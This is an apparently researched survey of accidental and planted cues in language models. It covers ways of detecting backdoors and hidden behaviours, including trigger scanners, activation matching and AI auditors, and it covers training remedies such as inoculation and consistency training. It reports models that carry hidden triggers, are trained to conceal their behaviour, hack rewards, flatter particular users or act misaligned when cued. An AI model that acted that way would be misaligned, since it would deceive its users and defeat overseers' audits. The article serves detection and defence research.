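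Cues can easily be this rare. If two independent features each occur in 1% of prompts, only one prompt in 10,000 contains both. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes planted backdoors whose trigger combines one phrase in the system prompt with another in the user's message.

A large developer can run 344,000 prompts, but checking the answers is harder. If an automated judge wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, the test produces about 344 false alarms and, on average, three real failures. Even a real failure doesn't reveal which feature of the prompt is the cue, because the prompt has many features. At the same failure rate, a service that answered ten million such prompts a day would give about 87 bad answers.

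A black-box search like SURF needs fewer prompts than random testing, but it has little information to guide it until a prompt produces at least a mild failure.

### Testing with cues from the training data

Testers who can read the training data can put likely cues into the test. This cue-matched evaluation has four steps:

1. List features that many training examples share, such as a topic, a layout or a system prompt.
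2. Rewrite standard test questions so that they contain one of these features but otherwise ask the same thing.
3. Give the model both versions many times and compare its answers.
4. Repeat the comparison on the model from before that stage of training, in case the feature changed its answers already.

Dubiński and colleagues could test this way because they had built their datasets and knew the cues. In ordinary data, finding the cues is the first step and the hardest.

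An independent researcher's small experiment from August 2026 shows how easy it is to overlook a cue. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 supposedly benign chat examples, intending the result as a well-behaved control. The software automatically added Qwen's default system prompt, which names the model and its maker, to every example. It also added that prompt to the tests, so the supposedly neutral condition contained the cue. Once the researcher noticed this and tested with and without the identity sentence, the rates of misaligned answers were as follows:

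| Model | With the identity sentence (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned, run 1 | 4.99 | 2.08 |
| Fine-tuned, run 2 | 5.20 | 1.05 |
| Fine-tuned, run 3 | 5.36 | 1.68 |

The choice of questions mattered as much as the cue. In the first run, the identity sentence made almost no difference on eight standard questions for emergent misalignment. Nearly all the difference appeared on 18 practical questions the researcher wrote, such as whether to borrow on a credit card to buy more of a falling stock.

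The effect is small, and its size depends on whether incoherent answers are counted. The table leaves them out, but the sentence also made the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent. With every answer counted, the gap in the first run shrinks from 2.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The chat data may also have contained some bad advice, since it came from a collection in which an audit judged about 6% of the preferred answers to be harmful. The cue was certainly an accident, but the misbehaviour may have come from that advice.

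### Reconstructing the cue from the model

Without the training data, testers can search for an input that triggers the behaviour. Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, treats this as an optimisation problem. For each class y, it looks for a mask m, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern d, which gives their new colours. It chooses them to minimise

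average over images x of loss(y, f((1 − m)·x + m·d)) + λ|m|.

Here f is the classifier, and the loss is small when f assigns the altered image to class y. The size of the mask is |m|, and λ controls how strongly the search penalizes large patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the method flags that class, because a planted trigger would provide a shortcut to it. But clean classifiers can have such shortcuts too, as the natural backdoors of Tao and colleagues show.

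*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) gives a version for language models. It looks for the sequence of tokens m that maximises

Maliciousness(the model's answer to m followed by x),

where x is an ordinary prompt. A language model has no short list of classes to try, so the search needs a measure of bad behaviour. It also has to choose among whole tokens, which it can't adjust gradually like the colour of a pixel. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible sequences of five.

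Microsoft researchers found a way to avoid most of this search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The model receives only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and continues from there under 510 different sampling settings. It often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
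2. **Find repeated strings.** The scanner removes boilerplate and collects pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, which should be low for a real trigger.
4. **Test the best ones.** It checks whether any of the ten strings with the lowest loss substantially changes the model's answers.

The loss for a candidate string is

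average over prompts of γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, which is surprisingly little for a real trigger. L_ent measures its uncertainty about the next tokens, which falls when a trigger forces a particular output. L_div measures how probable its normal answer remains, and a trigger lowers this too.

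The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence after a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same 95% calculation as above. The scanner also found a string that activated the backdoor in five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code, though one of these strings did not resemble the planted trigger. BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, had lower detection rates in all three model families where it finished within a day.

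This scanner could miss accidental cues for several reasons. It relies on memorised text with a fixed string, but the examples behind Tülu 3's denials of true inventions share only a type of question. Its second step discards system prompts as boilerplate, so it would probably have discarded the sentence that acted as the cue in the Qwen experiment. The test for insecure code requires a string to at least double the rate of vulnerable code, so it would miss an increase like the one CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. A lower threshold would let more chance differences pass.

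Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on semantic triggers, which depend on the meaning of a prompt rather than an exact string. They consider these closer to the undesirable mechanisms that arise naturally. Their methods start from a known behaviour and search for its trigger. One method trains a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. A sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into features that researchers can label, then shows which concepts the vector contains. If a model refuses whenever a message mentions fruit, the vector should contain features related to fruit.

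This worked for three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In a blind test, one researcher who knew only a model's fixed reply worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. But the replies, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit," contained strong hints about the triggers.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers found vectors that made it give the warning, but none recognisably related to peanuts. They had similar trouble recovering "Mars" from an unmodified Llama's knowledge of the planet's two moons. These failures are more relevant to accidental correlations than the successes are, because the behaviour was not a single fixed sentence tied to an artificial trigger.

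### Is a dormant behaviour visible in internal activity?

A model's internal activity often shows that a prompt contains a cue. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The autoencoders' features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But disabling many of the features that best detected the trigger rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. A feature that reveals a cue may therefore not help remove the behaviour.

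A behaviour is harder to find while its cue is absent. The August 2026 experiment tested this with a tool that translates the activity of one layer of Qwen into sentences. Without the identity sentence, the descriptions of the fine-tuned model did not measurably differ from those of the original on any of five qualities, including attention to risk and to harm. With the identity sentence, the descriptions became more person-like but no more related to harm. Among answers given with the identity sentence, the descriptions of misaligned and normal answers differed in their attitude to rules, risk and harm after only eight tokens. The tool could therefore detect misbehaviour as it happened but not while it was dormant. However, the samples were small and the behaviour was weak.

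A stronger method uses prompts that only resemble the cue. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean:

1. They fine-tune the public model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. They give both models a broad collection of other prompts.
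3. They rank these prompts by how much the models' activity still differs.

If s_l(x) is the suspect's activity at layer l on prompt x, and h_l(x) is the public model's, the fine-tuning minimises

average over prompts x of Σ_l ‖h_l(x) − s_l(x)‖².

The public model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour from ordinary prompts, but it does not learn the hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore differ most near the cue.

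One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The collection contained 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsessions with fictional franchises in general scored 2.7. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could guess the trigger. In all eight models with planted backdoors, prompts containing the actual trigger scored about seven standard deviations or more above ordinary prompts.

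Haselhorst and colleagues got weaker results when they tested two Chinese models for political censorship. Sensitive questions about China scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.9 in DeepSeek-7B, where no relevant group of prompts reached the top ten. The researchers had also written a few groups to be close to the triggers, so a random collection of prompts might reveal less.

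The method suits accidental correlations only if the cue is rare in ordinary prompts and the public model starts without the association. If the cue is common, the public model will learn the association during fine-tuning and the difference will disappear. Formatting habits such as LaTeX may be too common. Two models pretrained on much the same web text could also easily share the association.

### Letting an AI investigator look for hidden behaviour

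Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared such tools in full investigations. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any of the guesses was right:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate (%) |
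|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus messages that the model writes in the user's role | 53.2 |
| Chat, plus varied forced openings for the model's answers | 51.6 |
| Chat, plus a vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

In the three most successful setups, an auxiliary model wrote the varied inputs. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped with some models, but none did as well overall as these three. The honesty vector was harmful because it often made models report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

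One of the 14 behaviours depended on a cue much like an accidental one. The model gave purely positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this, and no tool based on internal activity helped. But when the model was made to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training data did. Using this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The same method might expose accidental cues, because a model fine-tuned on the shop's old messages would probably write messages from customers who give their order numbers.

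The investigator did worst on models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, succeeding only 22.2% of the time across all tools. Accidental correlations also come from examples, but developers don't normally train a model to conceal them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. The success rates also don't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm, because every model in the benchmark had a behaviour to find.

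### What theory rules out

Some planted backdoors are impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can add a hidden check that treats small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a digital signature for the rest of the application. If the signature is valid, the classifier approves the loan. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so the bank cannot feasibly find even one application where the hidden check changes the decision.

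A backdoor can be hidden in any classifier if the bank sees only the classifier's answers. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone with the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor. The proof assumes that some standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

In the stronger construction, the attacker leaves the data alone and manipulates the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not be undetectable in this sense. Accidental correlations also come from the data, so the proofs give little reason to think they can't be detected.

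Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different task, in which a defender sees one particular input and must decide whether it triggers a backdoor. They describe it as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
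4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical. With unlimited computing power, the best probability of success that a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)).

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Θ stands for a constant factor. If VC is 1,000, the defender's error is on the order of 0.1% when ε is one in a million, but the defender may do no better than guessing when ε is one in a thousand.

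In the proof, the defender uses the function's answers on a random sample of other inputs to predict its answer on the input in question, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable. A rare backdoor is easier to catch this way, because the samples seldom include inputs on which the attacker changed the answer. In random testing, by contrast, rare cues are the hardest to find.

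However, the strategy may need far too much computation. Christiano and colleagues also show, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes ordinary neural networks. An attacker who can choose any circuit in this class could scramble the function so that nobody can work out what it does.

### Why accidental correlations are different

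An accidental cue may be easier to find than a planted trigger because no attacker chose it to be hard to guess or scrambled the model to hide it. Inputs similar to the cue may also work, so a search may not need to find the exact cue. Even planted backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. They point out that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, but a developer who doesn't know about a correlation has no reason to do so.

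The main difficulty with accidental correlations is that there may be so many. Microsoft's scanner tests whether a model contains a planted backdoor, but a yes-or-no answer would be useless for accidental correlations because almost every large model probably has some, including the 13 that the researchers counted as clean. If a model had learned 10,000 accidental associations, ten of them harmful, a scanner that found 90% of the associations with no false alarms would return 9,000, about nine of them harmful.

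Developers would then have to decide which to investigate first. A reasonable measure for each cue is

P(cue) × [P(behaviour | cue) − P(behaviour | no cue)] × harm per occurrence.

Tülu 3's "I hope it is correct" may score high on the first two factors, but it does almost no harm. Insecure code for an industrial control system in Tibet is rare, but a single occurrence could be serious. Estimating the first factor requires data on real use, and estimating the second requires testing the model with and without the cue. The third factor, harm, requires a judgement about consequences, which cannot be made from the model's internal activity. The ranking by Haselhorst and colleagues measures only how unusual that activity is, so a harmless catchphrase could rank above a security vulnerability.

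## Can training make the remaining associations less harmful?

Training can weaken an association or make it appear less often, but every method requires the developer to know something in advance. Group-robust training requires knowing both the cue and the behaviour, inoculation prompting requires a description of the unwanted behaviour, and consistency training requires knowing how to vary a prompt in ways that should leave the answer unchanged. A developer who knows none of these things can still limit the damage by controlling how people use the model.

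### Minimising the error of the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a few badly handled examples hardly matter. In the refund example, the 1,000 messages fall into four groups:

| | Refused | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | 38 | 2 |
| No order number | 162 | 798 |

Suppose one model applies the shop's real rule to messages without an order number but refuses every message with one. Its error is 3.0 on the two paid messages with an order number and 0.1 on every other message, for an average of about 0.106. A second model ignores order numbers and has an error of 0.15 on every message. Ordinary training favors the model with the shortcut because its average error is lower.

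Group-robust training instead looks for the model weights θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of E_g[loss],

where g is one of the four groups and E_g[loss] is the average error in that group. The model with the shortcut now scores 3.0 and the other one 0.15, so training prefers the model that ignores order numbers.

The usual algorithm starts by giving every group the same weight. At each step, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and trains on the weighted errors. With η = 0.1 and the errors above, the two paid messages would have about 86% of the total weight after ten steps.

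In the best-known test on text, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs like those in SNLI, grouped by label and by whether they contained a negation word. Group-robust training raised accuracy in the worst group by about ten percentage points or more, but only when combined with measures such as early stopping. Without such measures, a large network can memorise the few examples in the smallest group and still rely on the negation shortcut for everything else.

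That task has three labels and one suspected cue. A chat model can show thousands of behaviours, and somebody would have to label every training answer for each one. Thirty yes-or-no cues and a single behaviour make about two billion groups, nearly all of them empty. An empty group has no error to minimise, so the method can't break an association that has no exceptions in the data, such as one created by a planted trigger. A developer who knows a cue well enough to label it can often repair the data directly. Group-robust training is therefore most useful when the data contain some counterexamples and writing more would be expensive.

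### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers can use inoculation prompting without a list of cues. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait they expect the data to teach, then leave the instruction out after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated prompts in Spanish and in capitals too. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still in capitals.

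Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less reason for the model to change in general. The simple model of the shop's refusals shows how this could work. Let b again be the general tendency, starting at −3, and let u be the weight of whatever instruction accompanies every training example. Training continues until the model shows the trait 95% of the time, which requires a score b + u of about 3. Because both weights have the same gradient, they share the necessary increase equally. With invented starting values for u, the results are:

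| Instruction during training | u at the start | Increase needed | b afterwards | Trait without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Request for the trait | 5.2 | 0.8 | −2.6 | 7% |

The request already produces the trait 90% of the time before training, so there is little left to learn and b barely changes. This fits a result from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose separate paper has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Prompts that elicited an unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning inoculated against it more effectively. In four settings, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted skill. To prevent a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, for example, Wichers and colleagues asked for code that passes the given tests and fails on other inputs.

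The instruction can even rely on something the model has just learned. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than asking for capitals.

A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, so inoculation against broad misalignment doesn't make a model's code secure.

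Tan and colleagues also tested a planted backdoor. They mixed 6,000 insecure coding answers, whose prompts contained a trigger string, with 6,000 secure answers whose prompts did not. To every example they added an instruction describing an assistant that is malicious only when the prompt contains "an unusual token". This largely stopped the trigger from causing misalignment, even though the instruction did not name the trigger, and the researchers did not have to sort good examples from bad. The plain "malicious, evil" instruction was much less effective. A developer would still have to guess roughly what kind of cue is in the data, because "an unusual token" describes a planted trigger well but doesn't describe an order number or the word "Tibet".

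Anthropic has used the method on a larger scale. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its better answers), and that Anthropic had started using it to train Claude.

### Would any fixed sentence do?

In the table above, even an irrelevant sentence absorbs half of the change, simply because it is always there. In 2026, researchers repeated seven of these setups and looked for this effect, which they call conditionalization. The model learns a trait mainly for prompts containing the fixed text that accompanied the trait in training. A test without that text then makes the trait look weaker than it is.

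They replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, and found that these suppressed some traits too. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, as did just training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant". But in the test with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences made both habits generalise better. Tan and colleagues had also found that a meaningless string did not prevent misalignment from insecure code.

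Conditionalization can also suppress wanted traits, as it did with fixed inoculation prompts in most of the setups. The researchers tried to counter this by using thousands of rephrasings of the instruction, so that no single wording accompanied every example. The wanted trait usually recovered, but in most setups the unwanted one also increased. With insecure code, rephrasing removed the whole benefit of inoculation.

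They conclude that conditionalization explains only part of the success of inoculation, and they cannot say how large that part is. Their models were small, and each data point came from a single training run. They also point out that some inoculation prompts ask for exactly what the training data show. Such a prompt leaves the model nothing to learn, so it blocks the wanted skill along with the unwanted trait.

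### When the remedy becomes a cue

An inoculated model can still have the trait. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts about writing code brought misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues show that the cues that trigger it can be hard to predict. They trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested them with harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts produced misaligned answers, but not in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code. Across all the system prompts they tried, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%.

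Their most striking result comes from the dataset of 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, in which a formatting instruction acts as the cue. They trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and then asked each one its name, using the cued format. Models trained without that system prompt answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation failed in one of the ten models, but when asked with no system prompt, four of them never gave the name and three gave it in at most 1% of answers.

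When the inoculation prompt was used again, the nine successfully inoculated models answered "Hitler" nearly every time. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of them but made others give the name in up to 90% of cases. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back at a substantial rate. Broad misalignment changed much less, from 11% without inoculation to 6% with it, and 13% when the inoculation prompt was present. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

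An explanation in the user's own message can become a cue in the same way. In the original work on emergent misalignment, models seemed safe after training on insecure code that users had requested for a lesson. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4.1 models trained on this data and asked them ordinary questions presented as material for a class. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none when the same questions were asked without that framing. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

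Inoculation can still reduce total harm, because few users write system prompts like these. The developer also chose one of the new cues and so can test for it, unlike an accidental correlation that nobody has noticed. But testing only the exact inoculation prompt would miss the related and opposite wordings.

### Training on the model's own answers

The cases above used answers that the trained model had not written itself. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and often on the reasoning it writes before them. Dubiński and colleagues imitated these two features separately. They had models write false answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for false answers, and kept that prompt for fine-tuning. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to general questions when the same prompt was present again:

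| Trained model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which the researchers then removed | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B with reasoning, which they kept | 3.1 |

GPT-4.1 was less misaligned after training on its own answers, and it gave no misaligned answers with harmless or opposite versions of the prompt. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Reasoning also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning gives the false answers a harmless explanation, such as that the user asked for them. But most of DeepSeek's improvement occurred even when the training data contained no reasoning text, so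 the empty reasoning tags that remained, or differences in answers written after reasoning, may matter more than the explanation.

These results may help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success. They trained models on the models' own answers and reasoning, and tested them without the inoculation prompt. When they instead rewrote the prompts afterwards and trained a model to imitate the finished answers, misalignment remained. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how many such cues remain in a model like Claude.

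### Rewarding the same answer to different versions of a prompt

Consistency training does not require a description of the bad behaviour. In one common form, a model answers a clean prompt and then learns to give the same answer when the prompt contains a potentially misleading cue. The shop could take a message without an order number, add one, and train the model to respond as it did to the original. The shop would need to specify only that the order number should make no difference, not whether the refund was due. Eisenstein proposes the same comparison as a test for spurious features.

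The simple model of refusals learned to refuse 63% of messages with an order number and 4.7% of those without one. Consistency training makes 4.7% the target for both, which pushes v, the weight of the cue, towards zero. But this helps only if the model responds well to messages without an order number. If b were high enough that the model refused 90% of those, training would teach it to refuse 90% of messages with an order number as well.

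Irpan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that consistency training reduces both sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Their models usually behaved well on clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) started from models they had trained to misbehave. They tested seven methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In five, the model produces its own training answers, for example by revising a draft or choosing the answer it is most confident in. The other two use pairs of clean and altered prompts and train the model so that either its answers or its internal activity match across each pair.

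The table shows the share of runs in which the problem became less common. The numbers in brackets are average changes in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points:

| Planted problem | Pooled runs | Matching internal activity | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Correlation in restaurant reviews | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
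| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Consistency training usually made sycophancy worse because the models were already sycophantic on clean prompts. They had learned this from a misleading correlation in about 20 arithmetic problems, in which the user's answer was always right and the assistant confirmed it. The examples fitted both checking the answer and simply agreeing, and the models learned to agree. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points on average in the versions without earlier assistant training and hardly changed it in the others. Ordinary post-training may therefore give some protection.

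Agreement between answers may not explain the improvements either. When Africa and Mani trained four models on single answers the models had written themselves, with no revision or selection, reward hacking and emergent misalignment still declined in most runs. Much of the benefit probably came from further training on the models' own text. As a side effect, consistency training raised the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

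### The restaurant reviews

The test closest to an accidental cue uses restaurant reviews. Africa and Mani kept only positive reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. They trained models on 2,019 of these to rate a review's sentiment as a number, then tested the models on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern, such as complaints that mention the ambiance. Two of the four groups in the two-by-two table were empty during the first round of training, so group-robust training could not have helped.

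The five methods that generate answers weakened the correlation about as often as they strengthened it, with average changes of less than four percentage points. This is unsurprising because sampling several answers to one review, or asking for the answer in another format, leaves the mention of ambiance in place, so a model that relies on that word can still answer consistently. Only removing or adding the cue can reveal the shortcut, so the developer still needs some idea of which words matter.

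Training to match answers reduced the correlation on average, but training to match internal activity increased it. With 20 runs each, neither result is statistically clear. The strong results for reward hacking are therefore poor evidence that consistency training would remove an unwanted link between a word and a behaviour.

### What rewards leave untouched

Reinforcement learning can improve a model in one setting and make it worse in another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small Gemma model to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question preceded by the label A or B. Alice answered correctly after label A and refused after label B, and Bob did the opposite. Each answer began with the character's name, so the researchers could see which character the model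 was imitating. At first, the model imitated each about half the time.

They then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A only. The model learned to answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions with label A and fell from 40% to zero on questions with label B. Training on label B had the opposite result. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them.

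Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture of policies, where a policy is a complete way of responding to prompts:

π(y | x) = Σ w_i π_i(y | x), with w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and w_i is the share of policy i, which depends on an adjustable number η_i. If training changes only these numbers, η_i changes at the rate

w_i × (r_i − r̄),

where r_i is the average reward of policy i on the training prompts and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a share of one half, and earn 0.6 and 0 on questions with label A. Then r̄ is 0.3, and η rises at a rate of 0.15 for Alice and falls at the same rate for Bob. Alice's refusals after label B have no influence, because no training prompt has that label.

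The formula also applies to policies that earn the same reward. Suppose that in the shop's model, an order-number shortcut has a share of 0.5, the real rule has 0.3, and bad answers have 0.2. If the training messages do not distinguish the shortcut from the rule, both earn a reward of 1, while bad answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so η rises at a rate of 0.10 for the shortcut and 0.06 for the rule. Reinforcement learning strengthens the shortcut more only because it was more common at the start.

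In a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded the model on three labels. Its accuracy rose to about 60% on those and fell to zero on the other three. Accuracy on the untrained setting also fell to zero when two different sets of questions replaced the artificial labels. In another version, the label was a year, and further training on 2025 and then 2026 never produced correct answers for 2027, because every policy in the mixture refused questions from that year.

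The researchers call their construction deliberately simple and do not claim that natural failures arise in the same way. An ordinary model may also contain a policy that works in both settings, which rewards could then select. Still, the experiment shows that a higher score on the training prompts is not evidence of improvement elsewhere. Tülu 3 still invented sympy results after training with rewards for correct mathematics. This could be a natural example of the same failure, but nobody has tested that explanation.

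### Limiting the effect in use

Some measures make an association less likely to cause harm without removing it. If an order number misleads a model mainly when the purchase date is missing, the shop can have the model request the date. But a model with a shortcut may be confident even when a message is ambiguous, like the sentiment model that Schwartz and Stanovsky tested. A fixed rule, such as requiring a purchase date before any refusal, is therefore safer than relying on the model's confidence. Under such a rule, some customers have to send an extra message, and the shop has to know which facts the decision depends on.

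A developer can put such a rule in the system prompt without further training, and system prompts made failures rarer in Murray and colleagues' tests of Claude. But a system prompt is also part of the input, so it can act as a cue, as it did for the inoculated models. Developers should therefore test a model with the exact system prompt used in the finished product, and repeat the tests whenever that prompt changes.

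Checking outputs requires no knowledge of the cue. In CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, a scanner that caught 90% of vulnerable programs would have cut the rate of vulnerable code from 27.2% to about 2.7% for the client in Tibet, and from 19% to 1.9% when the prompt had no added terms. The code for Tibet would still be vulnerable more often. This works only if a fault is visible in a single output, and a hidden preference like those in the Alpaca experiments can be spread across thousands of answers that are each acceptable.

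Catching rare failures this way can mean handling far more false alarms than failures, as in random testing. That may be acceptable if responding to an alarm takes little effort, such as generating a new answer, but not if a person has to read each one. The shop has an easier task, since it only needs to check refusals. If about a fifth of its messages still end in refusal, staff would review about 200 of every thousand. A mistaken refusal would then delay a refund instead of denying it.
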